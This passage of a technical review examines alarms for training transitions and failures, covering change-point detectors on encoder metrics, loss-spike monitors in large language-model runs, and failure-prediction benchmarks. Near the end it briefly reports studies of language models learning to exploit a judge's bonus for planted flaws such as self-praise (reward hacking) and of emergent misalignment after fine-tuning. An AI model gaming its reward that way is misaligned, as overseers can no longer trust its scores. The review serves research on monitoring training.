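Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and that developers of the largest models have a single run and no blocked versions to compare it with. Howe recommends building a library of blocked runs by removing either the training signal or the part of the architecture that a capability needs. Both were easy to identify for induction, but a developer would not know what to remove for a capability that nobody understands.

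## Tests of standard change-point detectors on training metrics

If a transition, unlike induction, has no known precursor, a developer could apply a general detector such as CUSUM to general measurements, such as the loss or statistics of the network's features. Kakati tested this approach on the image networks from the first section, whose loss kept falling while they abruptly lost information they had learned.

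### A loss of information with a known onset

The networks were encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, for use in later tasks. They learned by self-supervised training, which needs no labels. Training gives the encoder two views of the same object and adjusts its weights to make the outputs agree. An encoder could achieve this by giving the same output for every image, so the loss also includes a term, SIGReg, that pushes the outputs towards a standard normal distribution. Balestriero and LeCun proposed this method in *LeJEPA* (2025), and Kakati used a reduced version.

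The images came from a simpler configuration of the simulator that Kakati built for *Shared Is Not Enough* (2026). Each image shows the energy that a simulated particle deposits in a detector with four layers. The image depends on three factors: the particle's energy and two shape coordinates, which set how deep in the detector the deposits peak and how broad the peak is. The two views share all three factors and differ only in random noise, so the loss doesn't push the encoder to discard them. The program generated new images for every epoch, so memorized training images can't explain the decline.

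To measure readability, Kakati froze the encoder at each checkpoint and fitted a linear formula that predicts the three factors from the features. Readability is the average R² of these predictions on images not used for the fit. A run counts as declining if its readability ends at least 0.07 below its peak. The onset is the first checkpoint after the peak at which readability has fallen by at least a fifth of its total drop from peak to end. In the declining runs, median readability was 0.97 at the peak and 0.77 at the end. For a run with these values, the onset is the first checkpoint after the peak with readability at or below 0.93.

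Kakati settled on the onset rule after inspecting the readability curves of 131 runs, then applied it unchanged to 16 later runs. The rule was therefore not chosen blind, but it uses only readability, which left little room to favour a particular detector. Because it depends on a run's final readability, it can be used to score alarms after training but not to raise them during it.

The rule found 56 declines in the 147 runs. In 55 of these declines, the encoder lost almost exactly the same combination of the three factors. The cause is unknown. Declines still occurred without weight decay and with a constant learning rate, but no run declined when the shapes in the two views were only partly correlated.

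### Signals that improved during the decline

Kakati followed eleven signals that need no labels. One of them, RankMe, estimates how many directions the features make use of. It converts the singular values of the features, which measure their size along different directions, into shares p₁, p₂, … that sum to 1, and computes

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If ten directions have equal shares, RankMe is 10. Researchers usually watch for a fall in RankMe, because it can mean the features are collapsing into a few directions. Here RankMe rose during the decline.

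The declining runs looked better than comparable runs without a decline on eight of the eleven signals at every checkpoint after the onset. In every declining run, the checkpoint with the lowest loss and the one with the highest RankMe both came at or after the onset. Choosing by either measure gave readability a median of 0.21 below that of the best available checkpoint, the same shortfall as taking the last checkpoint.

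The detectors in this test responded to changes in either direction, so a sudden improvement in a signal at the onset could still have triggered a timely alarm. The loss showed little sudden improvement there. Its fitted trend was downward after the onset in all 28 declining runs in the alarm test, and was also downward before the onset in every one of those runs with enough earlier checkpoints to fit a trend.

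### How the alarm test worked

The alarm test used 41 runs, 28 with a decline and 13 without. The runs differed in the distribution of shapes and in the width of the projector, a small network attached to the encoder during training. Kakati cut off the records at epoch 150 for the wide projector and at epoch 300 for the default one. Two declines began too close to the cutoff to score, leaving 26 scored declines.

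CUSUM, EWMA and Page–Hinkley each monitored the loss, SIGReg, the standard deviation of the features, and many other feature statistics. Several of these statistics had more than one version, for example with and without subtracting the average feature values.

The thresholds came from control runs without a decline. Nine of the ten runs with default settings declined, which left too few to use as controls, so the control runs used images in which each shape coordinate fell into one of two nearly separate groups. Each projector had four control runs, and the threshold was 1.1 times the highest value the detector reached on any of them.

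Before applying the detectors, Kakati put the readings on a common scale in two ways.

- **The initial procedure** used the mean and standard deviation of the run's own readings from epochs 30 to 60. With checkpoints every ten epochs, that is only four readings. Seven of the 26 onsets fell within this period, so the baseline could already include part of the decline. An alarm before epoch 60 would also have used readings that a live detector doesn't have yet.
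- **The control-referenced procedure** compared each change between checkpoints with the controls' median change at the same epoch, then divided the difference by the controls' usual variability. Suppose RankMe rises by 1.1 between epochs 90 and 100, the controls typically rise by 0.5 and their usual variability is 0.2. The reading is then (1.1 − 0.5)/0.2 = 3. A live detector could use this procedure, since the controls are finished beforehand. Kakati designed it after seeing the results of the initial one.

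The Page–Hinkley statistic grows by 0.5 per checkpoint even if every reading is zero, because its formula subtracts 0.5 from every reading and tracks movement in both directions. Over the 28 checkpoints from epoch 30 to epoch 300, this growth adds up to 14. The threshold must be above 14 to avoid alarms on flat controls, which makes the detector slow to react early in a run.

A detector's first alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs of the onset, before or after. This window covers three checkpoints, the onset and its two neighbours. A detector that always raised its first alarm at a random checkpoint would be timely in about 11% of the default runs and 23% of the shorter wide-projector records. Over 26 declines, it would raise three to six timely alarms by chance.

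### At best nine timely alarms in 26 declines

Three signals reached nine timely alarms with their best combination of detector, version and procedure, which Kakati picked after seeing the results.

| Signal | What it measures | Timely alarms in 26 declines | Alarms in 13 runs without a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | The number of dimensions the features occupy locally | 9 | 6 or 7 |
| α-ReQ, average not subtracted | How quickly the features' spread falls off from one direction to the next | 9 | 5 |
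| SIGReg | How far the outputs are from a normal distribution | 9 | 2 |

RankMe produced six timely alarms. The loss and the standard deviation of the features produced four each, which is within the range expected from random alarms.

Even a score of nine is weak evidence, because it is the best of more than 160 combinations. A detector with a 17% chance of a timely alarm in each run, midway between the two random rates, would score nine or more about once in 40 attempts, so a few such scores among 160 combinations would not be surprising.

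The result for SIGReg is harder to attribute to chance, because a detector that raises few alarms in uneventful runs is less likely to raise a timely one by luck. SIGReg is also part of the loss, so monitoring it takes almost no extra compute. But six of its nine timely alarms came from wide-projector runs, and all nine depended on the initial procedure with its four-reading baseline. Its false-alarm rate of 2 in 13 has a 95% interval from 2% to 45%. Confirming the result would require a test on new runs with the detector and threshold fixed in advance.

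The control-referenced procedure improved the results for some signals. For one version of κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, it greatly reduced false alarms while keeping about the same number of timely ones. For TwoNN with Page–Hinkley, it added timely alarms only in wide-projector runs, where the detector also raised alarms in most of the runs that had no decline.

### A signal that worked by accident

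Another signal, a variant of LiDAR, did far better. *LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original measure, which resembles RankMe but is meant to count only directions that distinguish one input from another. Computing LiDAR takes four steps.

1. Make several altered versions of each of many inputs. The versions of one input form a group.
2. Compute the covariance of the features within the groups, Σ_w, and the covariance of the group averages, Σ_b.
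3. Combine them as Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2). This gives less weight to directions that vary a lot within groups.
4. Convert the eigenvalues of this matrix into shares and apply the same exponential formula as in RankMe.

Thilak and colleagues recommended LiDAR for monitoring, and their runs with another self-supervised method supported this. In those runs, RankMe rose early and then fell, far from the point of best performance, while LiDAR followed performance more closely. In Kakati's test, however, ordinary LiDAR gave at most three timely alarms.

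For ordinary LiDAR, the images in each group share both energy and shape, like the two training views. Kakati mistakenly first built groups whose images shared energy but differed in shape. With these groups and the control-referenced procedure, CUSUM and EWMA flagged 23 to 25 of the 26 declines in time and raised at most one false alarm in the 13 other runs. With ordinary groups, the same detectors and procedure flagged at most one decline. The contrast remained with a second set of images and with different values of a small constant in the formula.

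The variant worked because its groups differed mainly in energy, so the largest eigenvalue tracked how strongly the features represented energy. The decline reduced this eigenvalue's share of the total, which made the shares more even and raised LiDAR. For example, if the shares of three eigenvalues change from 80%, 10% and 10% to 50%, 25% and 25%, LiDAR rises from 1.9 to 2.8. The drop in the largest eigenvalue's share explained a median of 98% of the change in log LiDAR.

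The comparison separates the effect of the signal from that of the detector. With the same runs, detectors and method of setting thresholds, changing the images in the groups raised the number of timely alarms from at most one to at least 23. CUSUM and EWMA could therefore detect this decline quickly when the signal carried enough information about it. None of the three detectors gave more than nine timely alarms on any of the ordinary signals.

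But nobody could build this variant for a normal training run, because it requires knowing which factors generate the images and being able to change the shape while keeping the energy fixed. It also works only because energy was part of the combination that the encoders lost. When Kakati added noise to the features of runs without a decline, noise that disturbed the energy reading produced timely alarms in 12 to 14 of 21 runs, while noise that disturbed the shape reading produced none, so the variant would probably miss a decline that affected only shape. LiDAR also rose during the decline, so a user who treated it as a quality score would have read the decline as an improvement.

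### Three related detectors and four controls

The ordinary signals may still contain a usable warning despite Kakati's low scores. CUSUM, EWMA and Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, all detect shifts in one series at a time. Kakati did not test GLR, Bayesian detection, e-detectors or a detector that combines several signals. A combined detector might detect a pattern that is too faint in any single signal.

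The thresholds are also uncertain. By the ranking argument behind Howe's forecast intervals, a new run of the same kind as the four controls has a 20% chance of exceeding all of them even without any decline. The extra factor of 1.1 lowers this chance by an unknown amount. Without that factor, lowering it to 5% would take 19 controls.

The 20% is also only an average, and one in 20 such sets of controls would give a false-alarm rate above 53%. Even with 100 calibration points, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) finds a noticeable chance that a threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate has a true rate above 15%. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of failure alarms for robots, gives no false-alarm rate for its runs on real robots, because five calibration runs are too few to set a threshold for a 10% rate.

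Kakati's controls also had a different shape distribution from the monitored runs, so their drift and noise may have differed too. Some runs with the controls' shape distribution lost much of their readability partway through and then recovered. If any of the four controls did this, the threshold may have been too high to detect a real decline.

The runs without a decline pose a similar problem. Some used a shape distribution that rarely led to a decline within 300 epochs, but all six runs that Kakati trained on it for 1,000 epochs declined. An alarm in a shorter run that did not decline counts as false, even though the run might have declined with more training.

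### Another signal that needs no labels

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) proposes a different way to monitor self-supervised encoders. The method fits clusters to the features and compares the clusters' tightness, β, with a critical value, β_c. This critical value is 1 divided by the features' largest variance in any direction. Above β_c, a single cluster at the centre becomes unstable and can split into several.

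Yang removed one stabilizing part of the method and trained an encoder on small photographs. The ratio β/β_c separated from a healthy run's by epoch 2, but cluster accuracy separated only by epoch 10. By epoch 50, accuracy was about 25%, compared with 55% in the healthy run. When Yang instead reduced the batch size, the ratio also separated by epoch 2, but accuracy ended higher, at about 70%. An alarm based on the size of the separation would not show whether the change was harmful.

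Yang ran each condition only once and chose the thresholds afterwards. With only one healthy run, we cannot tell how often two healthy runs would differ by as much. In a separate experiment on grokking, the ratio passed 1 within the first 60 steps of all 15 runs, including three that did not generalize within 50,000 steps. An alarm at this crossing would have been false in every run that did not generalize.

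### Detecting changes imposed on cooperating agents

As in Yang's encoder experiments, the experimenters introduced the disturbance in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026). Two agents learned a joint task by trial and error and received the same reward. A speaker saw the target's colour and sent a message, and a listener had to move to the landmark of that colour. Halfway through training, at episode 20,000, the experimenters either changed the landmarks' colours or moved the reward to the landmark farthest from the original target.

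Their detector monitors the return, the total reward in each episode. It first averages the last eight returns to give R̄, then computes

V_n = β(R̄_n − R̄_{n−1})² + (1 − β)V_{n−1}, with β = 2/3.

Successive averages share seven returns, so their difference is one eighth of the difference between the newest return and the one eight episodes earlier. V therefore measures how erratic the returns have recently been. If the average return drops permanently but the spread of the returns stays the same, V rises for about eight episodes and then falls back to its earlier level.

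The last stage is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the ten latest values of V with earlier ones in a window of 25. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and ranges from 0 to 1. The test raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds 0.92, which happens only when the two sets of values barely overlap.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva compared the full detector with two simpler versions, one that tests the averaged returns directly and one that tests the raw returns. The table gives means over three seeds, with standard deviations for the delays. The last column is the 20,000 episodes before the shift divided by the number of alarms during them.

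| Change and detector | Delay in episodes | Alarms before the shift | Further alarms after the first detection | Episodes per alarm before the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, full detector | 251 ± 196 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 1,870 |
| Reward, averaged returns | 104 ± 77 | 298 | 286 | 67 |
| Reward, raw returns | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 | 0 | – |
| Colours, full detector | 262 ± 57 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 2,410 |
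| Colours, averaged returns | 52 ± 49 | 300 | 296 | 67 |
| Colours, raw returns | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0.3 | 0 | – |

With averaged returns, the detector raised a false alarm every 67 episodes before the shift. It also had the shortest delays after the shift, but these are not evidence of detection, because random alarms at the same rate would also follow the shift after about 67 episodes. Overlapping averages are strongly correlated, so their normal fluctuations trigger the test.

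The full detector did better than chance. In each scenario, random alarms at the pre-shift rate would have less than a 1% chance of producing an average delay this short over three runs. However, the detector raised about 20 alarms per run, and only one of them marked the shift.

The delays also suggest that the detector responded to something other than the shift itself, perhaps erratic returns while the agents relearned the task. Its test window and averaging together cover only about the last 35 episodes, but in all three colour-change runs the first alarm came more than 100 episodes after the shift. By then, the detector was comparing post-shift episodes only with each other.

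Small changes to the settings had large effects. In the colour-change runs, averaging over ten returns instead of eight increased the mean delay from 262 to 1,100 episodes, and averaging over five increased it to 674. With β at 0.5, the delay fell to 142 episodes, but the detector raised 44 alarms before the shift. With β at 1, it missed the shift in all three runs. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva compared these settings on the same seeds they used for the colour-change results, so those results probably look better than they would on new runs.

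### Imposed changes and changes within learning

Detection delays are easy to measure for an imposed change because its exact timing is known, but a change that arises within learning usually has no exact date. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a judge that gave a bonus for a planted flaw, such as self-praise. The bonus was available from the start, but the models began to exploit it only later. To date the onset, the team applied 12 pairs of thresholds to the extra reward and the flaw's frequency among high-scoring answers. In one run, the resulting dates ranged from step 301 to step 443.

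Detection also depends on the type of change. When the reward moves to another landmark, what the agents have learned stops working and their returns can drop at once. A new ability may instead improve returns gradually, as ordinary learning does, and the agents' detector responds little to gradual changes because it squares the small differences between successive averages.

Checking delays against the usual spacing of alarms also applies to transitions within learning, and so does the sensitivity to smoothing and settings. The false-alarm count applies less well, because Saberi Khomami and Vassileva treat every alarm before episode 20,000, when they first changed the environment, as false. The agents were learning to communicate during those episodes, so some of the alarms may have marked real transitions in that learning. Telling these apart from false alarms would require a separate record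 of when the agents acquired each part of the skill.

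## Alarms in large training runs

Developers of large language models already run automatic alarms during training, mostly to catch failures. These alarms commonly target loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss that may fade within a few steps or ruin the run. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has published two such alarm rules in detail.

### Loss monitors that restart a run

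*K2-V2* (2025), the developers' report on a model with 70 billion parameters, describes a rule that checks a window of recent losses at every training step and raises an alarm if two conditions hold at once.

- The lowest loss in the window is above a fixed floor. A single step back in the normal range prevents an alarm, so the rule ignores brief spikes.
- The highest loss in the window is above a second, higher limit. This prevents alarms when the loss is slightly raised but steady.

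The rule uses a short window with low limits to alert the engineers, and a longer window with higher limits to both alert them and restart training from the last checkpoint before the spike. The team rolls back only for wide spikes because these sometimes harmed the model's later test results, while narrow ones often correct themselves.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) covers a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters and gives the settings of a similar monitor for the largest one.

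| Level | Steps in window | Every loss above | Highest loss above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Notification |
| Restart | 10 | 0.97 | 1.2 | Rollback to a checkpoint |

Ten losses of 1.0 in a row would trigger only an alert, but if one of them were 1.3, the run would restart. This monitor checks the loss every 30 minutes, so it can raise the alarm up to half an hour after a spike has met the conditions. The delay wastes compute, but the rollback undoes the spike's effect on the weights.

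Both levels use absolute loss limits, which the team notes need retuning if the normal loss shifts. The largest model's loss averaged 0.88 at the end of its first training phase. In the second phase, which used different data, the loss started at about 1.10 and ended at 0.98. With the limits in the table, ordinary second-phase losses would set off constant alerts, and one noisy step above 1.2 could cause a restart.

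Neither monitor's description includes a false-alarm rate. The team rolled back the largest model by more than one checkpoint interval 40 times, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike. But these counts don't measure the monitor's accuracy, because engineers ordered some of the rollbacks themselves.

Restarting doesn't always solve the problem either. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed training from step 199,500, but the loss kept spiking at almost the same place until they went back to step 196,000. Soon afterwards, the run resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 and only got through another unstable stretch when it went back to an earlier checkpoint. The team deliberately set no limit on repeated restarts, because an engineer can tell from them that the checkpoint itself may be the problem.

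### A z-score based on medians

To count spikes after training, the team used a different rule, which adapts to the level and noise of the loss. It computes a robust local z-score,

z_t = (y_t − m_t) / (1.4826 × MAD_t),

where y_t is the loss at step t and m_t is the median loss over a window of past steps covering 1% of the run. MAD_t is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between the losses in the window and their rolling median. The factor 1.4826 makes this distance comparable to a standard deviation when the noise is Gaussian.

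Suppose the last seven losses were 0.90, 0.88, 0.91, 0.89, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.89. Their median is 0.90. For simplicity, we measure every distance from this one median, which gives 0, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0.02 and 0.01, with a median of 0.01. If the next loss is 0.99, the z-score is 0.09/0.0148, or about 6.1.

A score above 5 opens a spike episode, which ends once the score has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. If the next losses are 0.95, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90 and the baseline stays the same, the scores are 3.4, 1.3, 0.7 and 0. The episode continues through the score of 3.4 and ends after the other three. The live monitor would not react, because only one loss in the episode exceeds 0.97.

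Using medians keeps an old spike from hiding a new one. If the 0.92 in the window had been 1.50, the median and the MAD would not change, and the new loss would still score 6.1. With a mean and standard deviation, the old spike would raise the mean to 0.98 and the standard deviation to 0.23, and the new loss would score only 0.04.

In the first phase, the largest model had 83 episodes on the path that led to the final weights and 184 on branches the team discarded. Half of the 83 lasted four steps or fewer, too short for a restart test that needs ten high losses in a row. The team scored the discarded branches against the baseline of the path it eventually kept, so a live version would have to use the run's own recent losses.

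### Gradient norm before a spike

The gradient norm measures the overall size of the gradient at a training step. The training program usually computes it anyway, so it is an obvious candidate for an earlier warning. The K2 Team modelled the chance that a spike would begin at each step of the largest model's run, accounting for recent spikes and restarts. Only the gradient norm in the last ten steps before a spike clearly predicted it. A rise of one standard deviation in the norm's logarithm was associated with 1.9 times the odds of a spike in the first phase and 1.8 times in the second. Readings from 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve the prediction.

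The team does not count even the late rise as an independent warning, because it may be part of the spike itself. The rise would also make a poor alarm because spikes are rare. The first phase had 267 episodes over more than 210,000 steps, or at most about one per 790 steps. If the relationship holds for large rises, a spike is about seven times as likely when the gradient norm is three standard deviations above normal, but the chance that one begins at the next step is still less than 1%.

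### Predicting failures in 300 runs

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested failure monitors on logs from public language-model runs, controlling the rate of false alarms. It matched each of 100 failed runs with two healthy runs from the same source. The failures included jumps in loss that never recovered and collapses in reward during reinforcement learning.

In the online test, each monitor received a run's log at up to four points between 10% and 90% of the planned training, all before any failure. It could raise one alarm per run. The team set the thresholds on runs from other sources, aiming for a false alarm in one of every five healthy runs.

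The monitors included simple rules, classifiers trained on past runs, and general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One classifier applied boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, to statistics of the training curves. The language models also received the run's settings, description and code. In the table, lead and compute are shares of a run's planned training, and the brackets show 95% intervals.

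| Monitor | Failures caught | Median lead | Compute saved per failed run | Compute lost per healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-spike rule | 17% [10, 25] | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% [21, 39] | 17% | 11% | 16% |
| Logistic classifier | 35% [26, 44] | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Boosted trees | 41% [32, 51] | 60% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% [14, 30] | 6% | 4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% [21, 38] | 8% | 7% | 16% |
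| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% [27, 46] | 9% | 7% | 15% |

A threshold on the KL divergence caught 51% of failures, but the table leaves it out because the team had used the KL divergence to label 38 of the 100 failures.

Random alarms in 20% of runs would catch about 20% of failures, so the loss-spike rule did no better than chance. The boosted trees caught about twice as many failures as random alarms would. The interval for the boosted trees overlaps widely with GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the test doesn't show which is better.

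Even with the trees, stopping every run that triggers an alarm would save the equivalent of 20 full runs among the 100 failures but lose the equivalent of 34 among the 200 healthy runs. Acting on the other monitors' alarms would also lose more than it saves. The balance gets worse when failures are rarer. If one run in 20 fails, the trees would raise more than nine false alarms for each correct one.

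The trees' median lead of 60% means that at least half of their correct alarms came within the first 40% of planned training. The trees may have been identifying runs that were at risk from the start instead of detecting the onset of a failure.

A separate test measured how the signal fades with distance from the failure. Each monitor received a stretch of data covering 10% of the planned training and ending 2%, 5% or 10% before the failure. Each healthy run was paired with a failed run, and the monitor received the same stretch from both. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

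| End of the stretch | Boosted trees | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% before the failure | 0.72 (0.66 to 0.78) | 0.73 (0.68 to 0.78) | 0.73 (0.68 to 0.78) |
| 5% before the failure | 0.66 (0.60 to 0.73) | 0.64 (0.58 to 0.69) | 0.67 (0.62 to 0.73) |
| 10% before the failure | 0.65 (0.57 to 0.72) | 0.61 (0.55 to 0.68) | 0.67 (0.62 to 0.74) |

The logs therefore contain a weak warning, mostly in recent readings. The two GPT-5.6 models scored 0.53 to 0.56 when they received only the first 10% of a run. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better warning may come from the data, outputs, gradients and checkpoints, which these logs don't fully capture.

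### Reference curves and internal signals

The loss is more informative when compared with a reference. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided each run's loss by its final value and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. Models of different sizes follow almost the same curve if their learning-rate schedules, numbers of tokens per weight and optimizer averaging times match. In a run with 1.8 billion weights, a numerical fault made the normalized loss depart from this curve well before the raw loss began to rise.

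This removes much of the drift that makes a fixed threshold fail, and the reference runs can be much smaller than the monitored one. But the final loss of a live run isn't known yet, so the user has to predict it, and an error in that prediction rescales the whole curve. Developmental transitions may also occur at different fractions of training in models of different sizes. In Aoyama and colleagues' formula, when induction heads form depends on batch size and context size but not on model size, so they could form at a different fraction of a larger run.

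Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, monitored a fault closer to its source. They trained a model with 8 billion weights and deliberately reduced the precision of one step in the attention calculation. In theory, the resulting errors accumulate in a few directions, so they measured how concentrated recent weight changes were. In one run, this measure departed from the baseline while the loss and gradient norm were both still falling, about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. As with Howe's previous-token alarm, the early warning came from knowing the mechanism in advance.

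General feature statistics did worse in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026), which compared a combined alarm on such statistics with a simple threshold on held-out loss. The combined alarm went off anywhere from 10 steps before the loss alarm to 50 steps after it. It also raised a false alarm on the healthy branch in all three test splits, even though its thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations from normal. The healthy runs differed from one another by more than the variation within each run. For example, RankMe was 814.2 in one run and about 813 in the other two, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within a run. Two reference runs were too few to show how much a third healthy run might differ.

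### Failures and new abilities

Spike alarms are weak evidence about developmental transitions because they respond only when the loss rises. A new ability usually lowers the loss, which makes the z-score negative. The change can also be too slow to stand out. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the loss fell by 0.40 nats over the 8,500 steps in which induction heads formed. With a 500-step window, 1% of that run, the rolling median would lag behind the falling loss by only about 0.01 nats.

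An ability that helps on few tokens is even harder to detect in the average loss. If it lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand, the average falls by only 0.002 nats. In one of the K2 Team's examples, the largest model's loss normally fluctuated by about 0.012 nats, six times as much. A CUSUM for downward shifts could add up such small differences. With an average run length of a million steps, the first-order formula gives a delay of about 1,000 steps, but this estimate assumes independent noise, a sudden drop and no drift. In Kakati's smaller networks, alarms on the loss did no better than chance.

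The scores for failure monitors don't measure how well a monitor detects developmental transitions either. These transitions are a normal part of healthy runs, so a correct alarm for a new ability would count as a false alarm in the test by Zhao and colleagues.

Searches of arXiv on 4 December 2026 for work on loss spikes, instability and training faults found no developer-published live alarm for developmental transitions. The searches did not target such alarms or cover developers' own websites, so one may exist.

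The closest match was *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow examples of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. A trained classifier estimated the level of misalignment at each checkpoint, and an alarm was raised when the estimate first crossed 6%. Among 24 runs in which both the estimate and the measured level crossed this limit, the alarm came early in four, at the measured crossing in 16 and late in four. The median lead was therefore zero, which makes the alarm a nowcast in Howe's terms. All five false positives came from runs that later crossed the limit.
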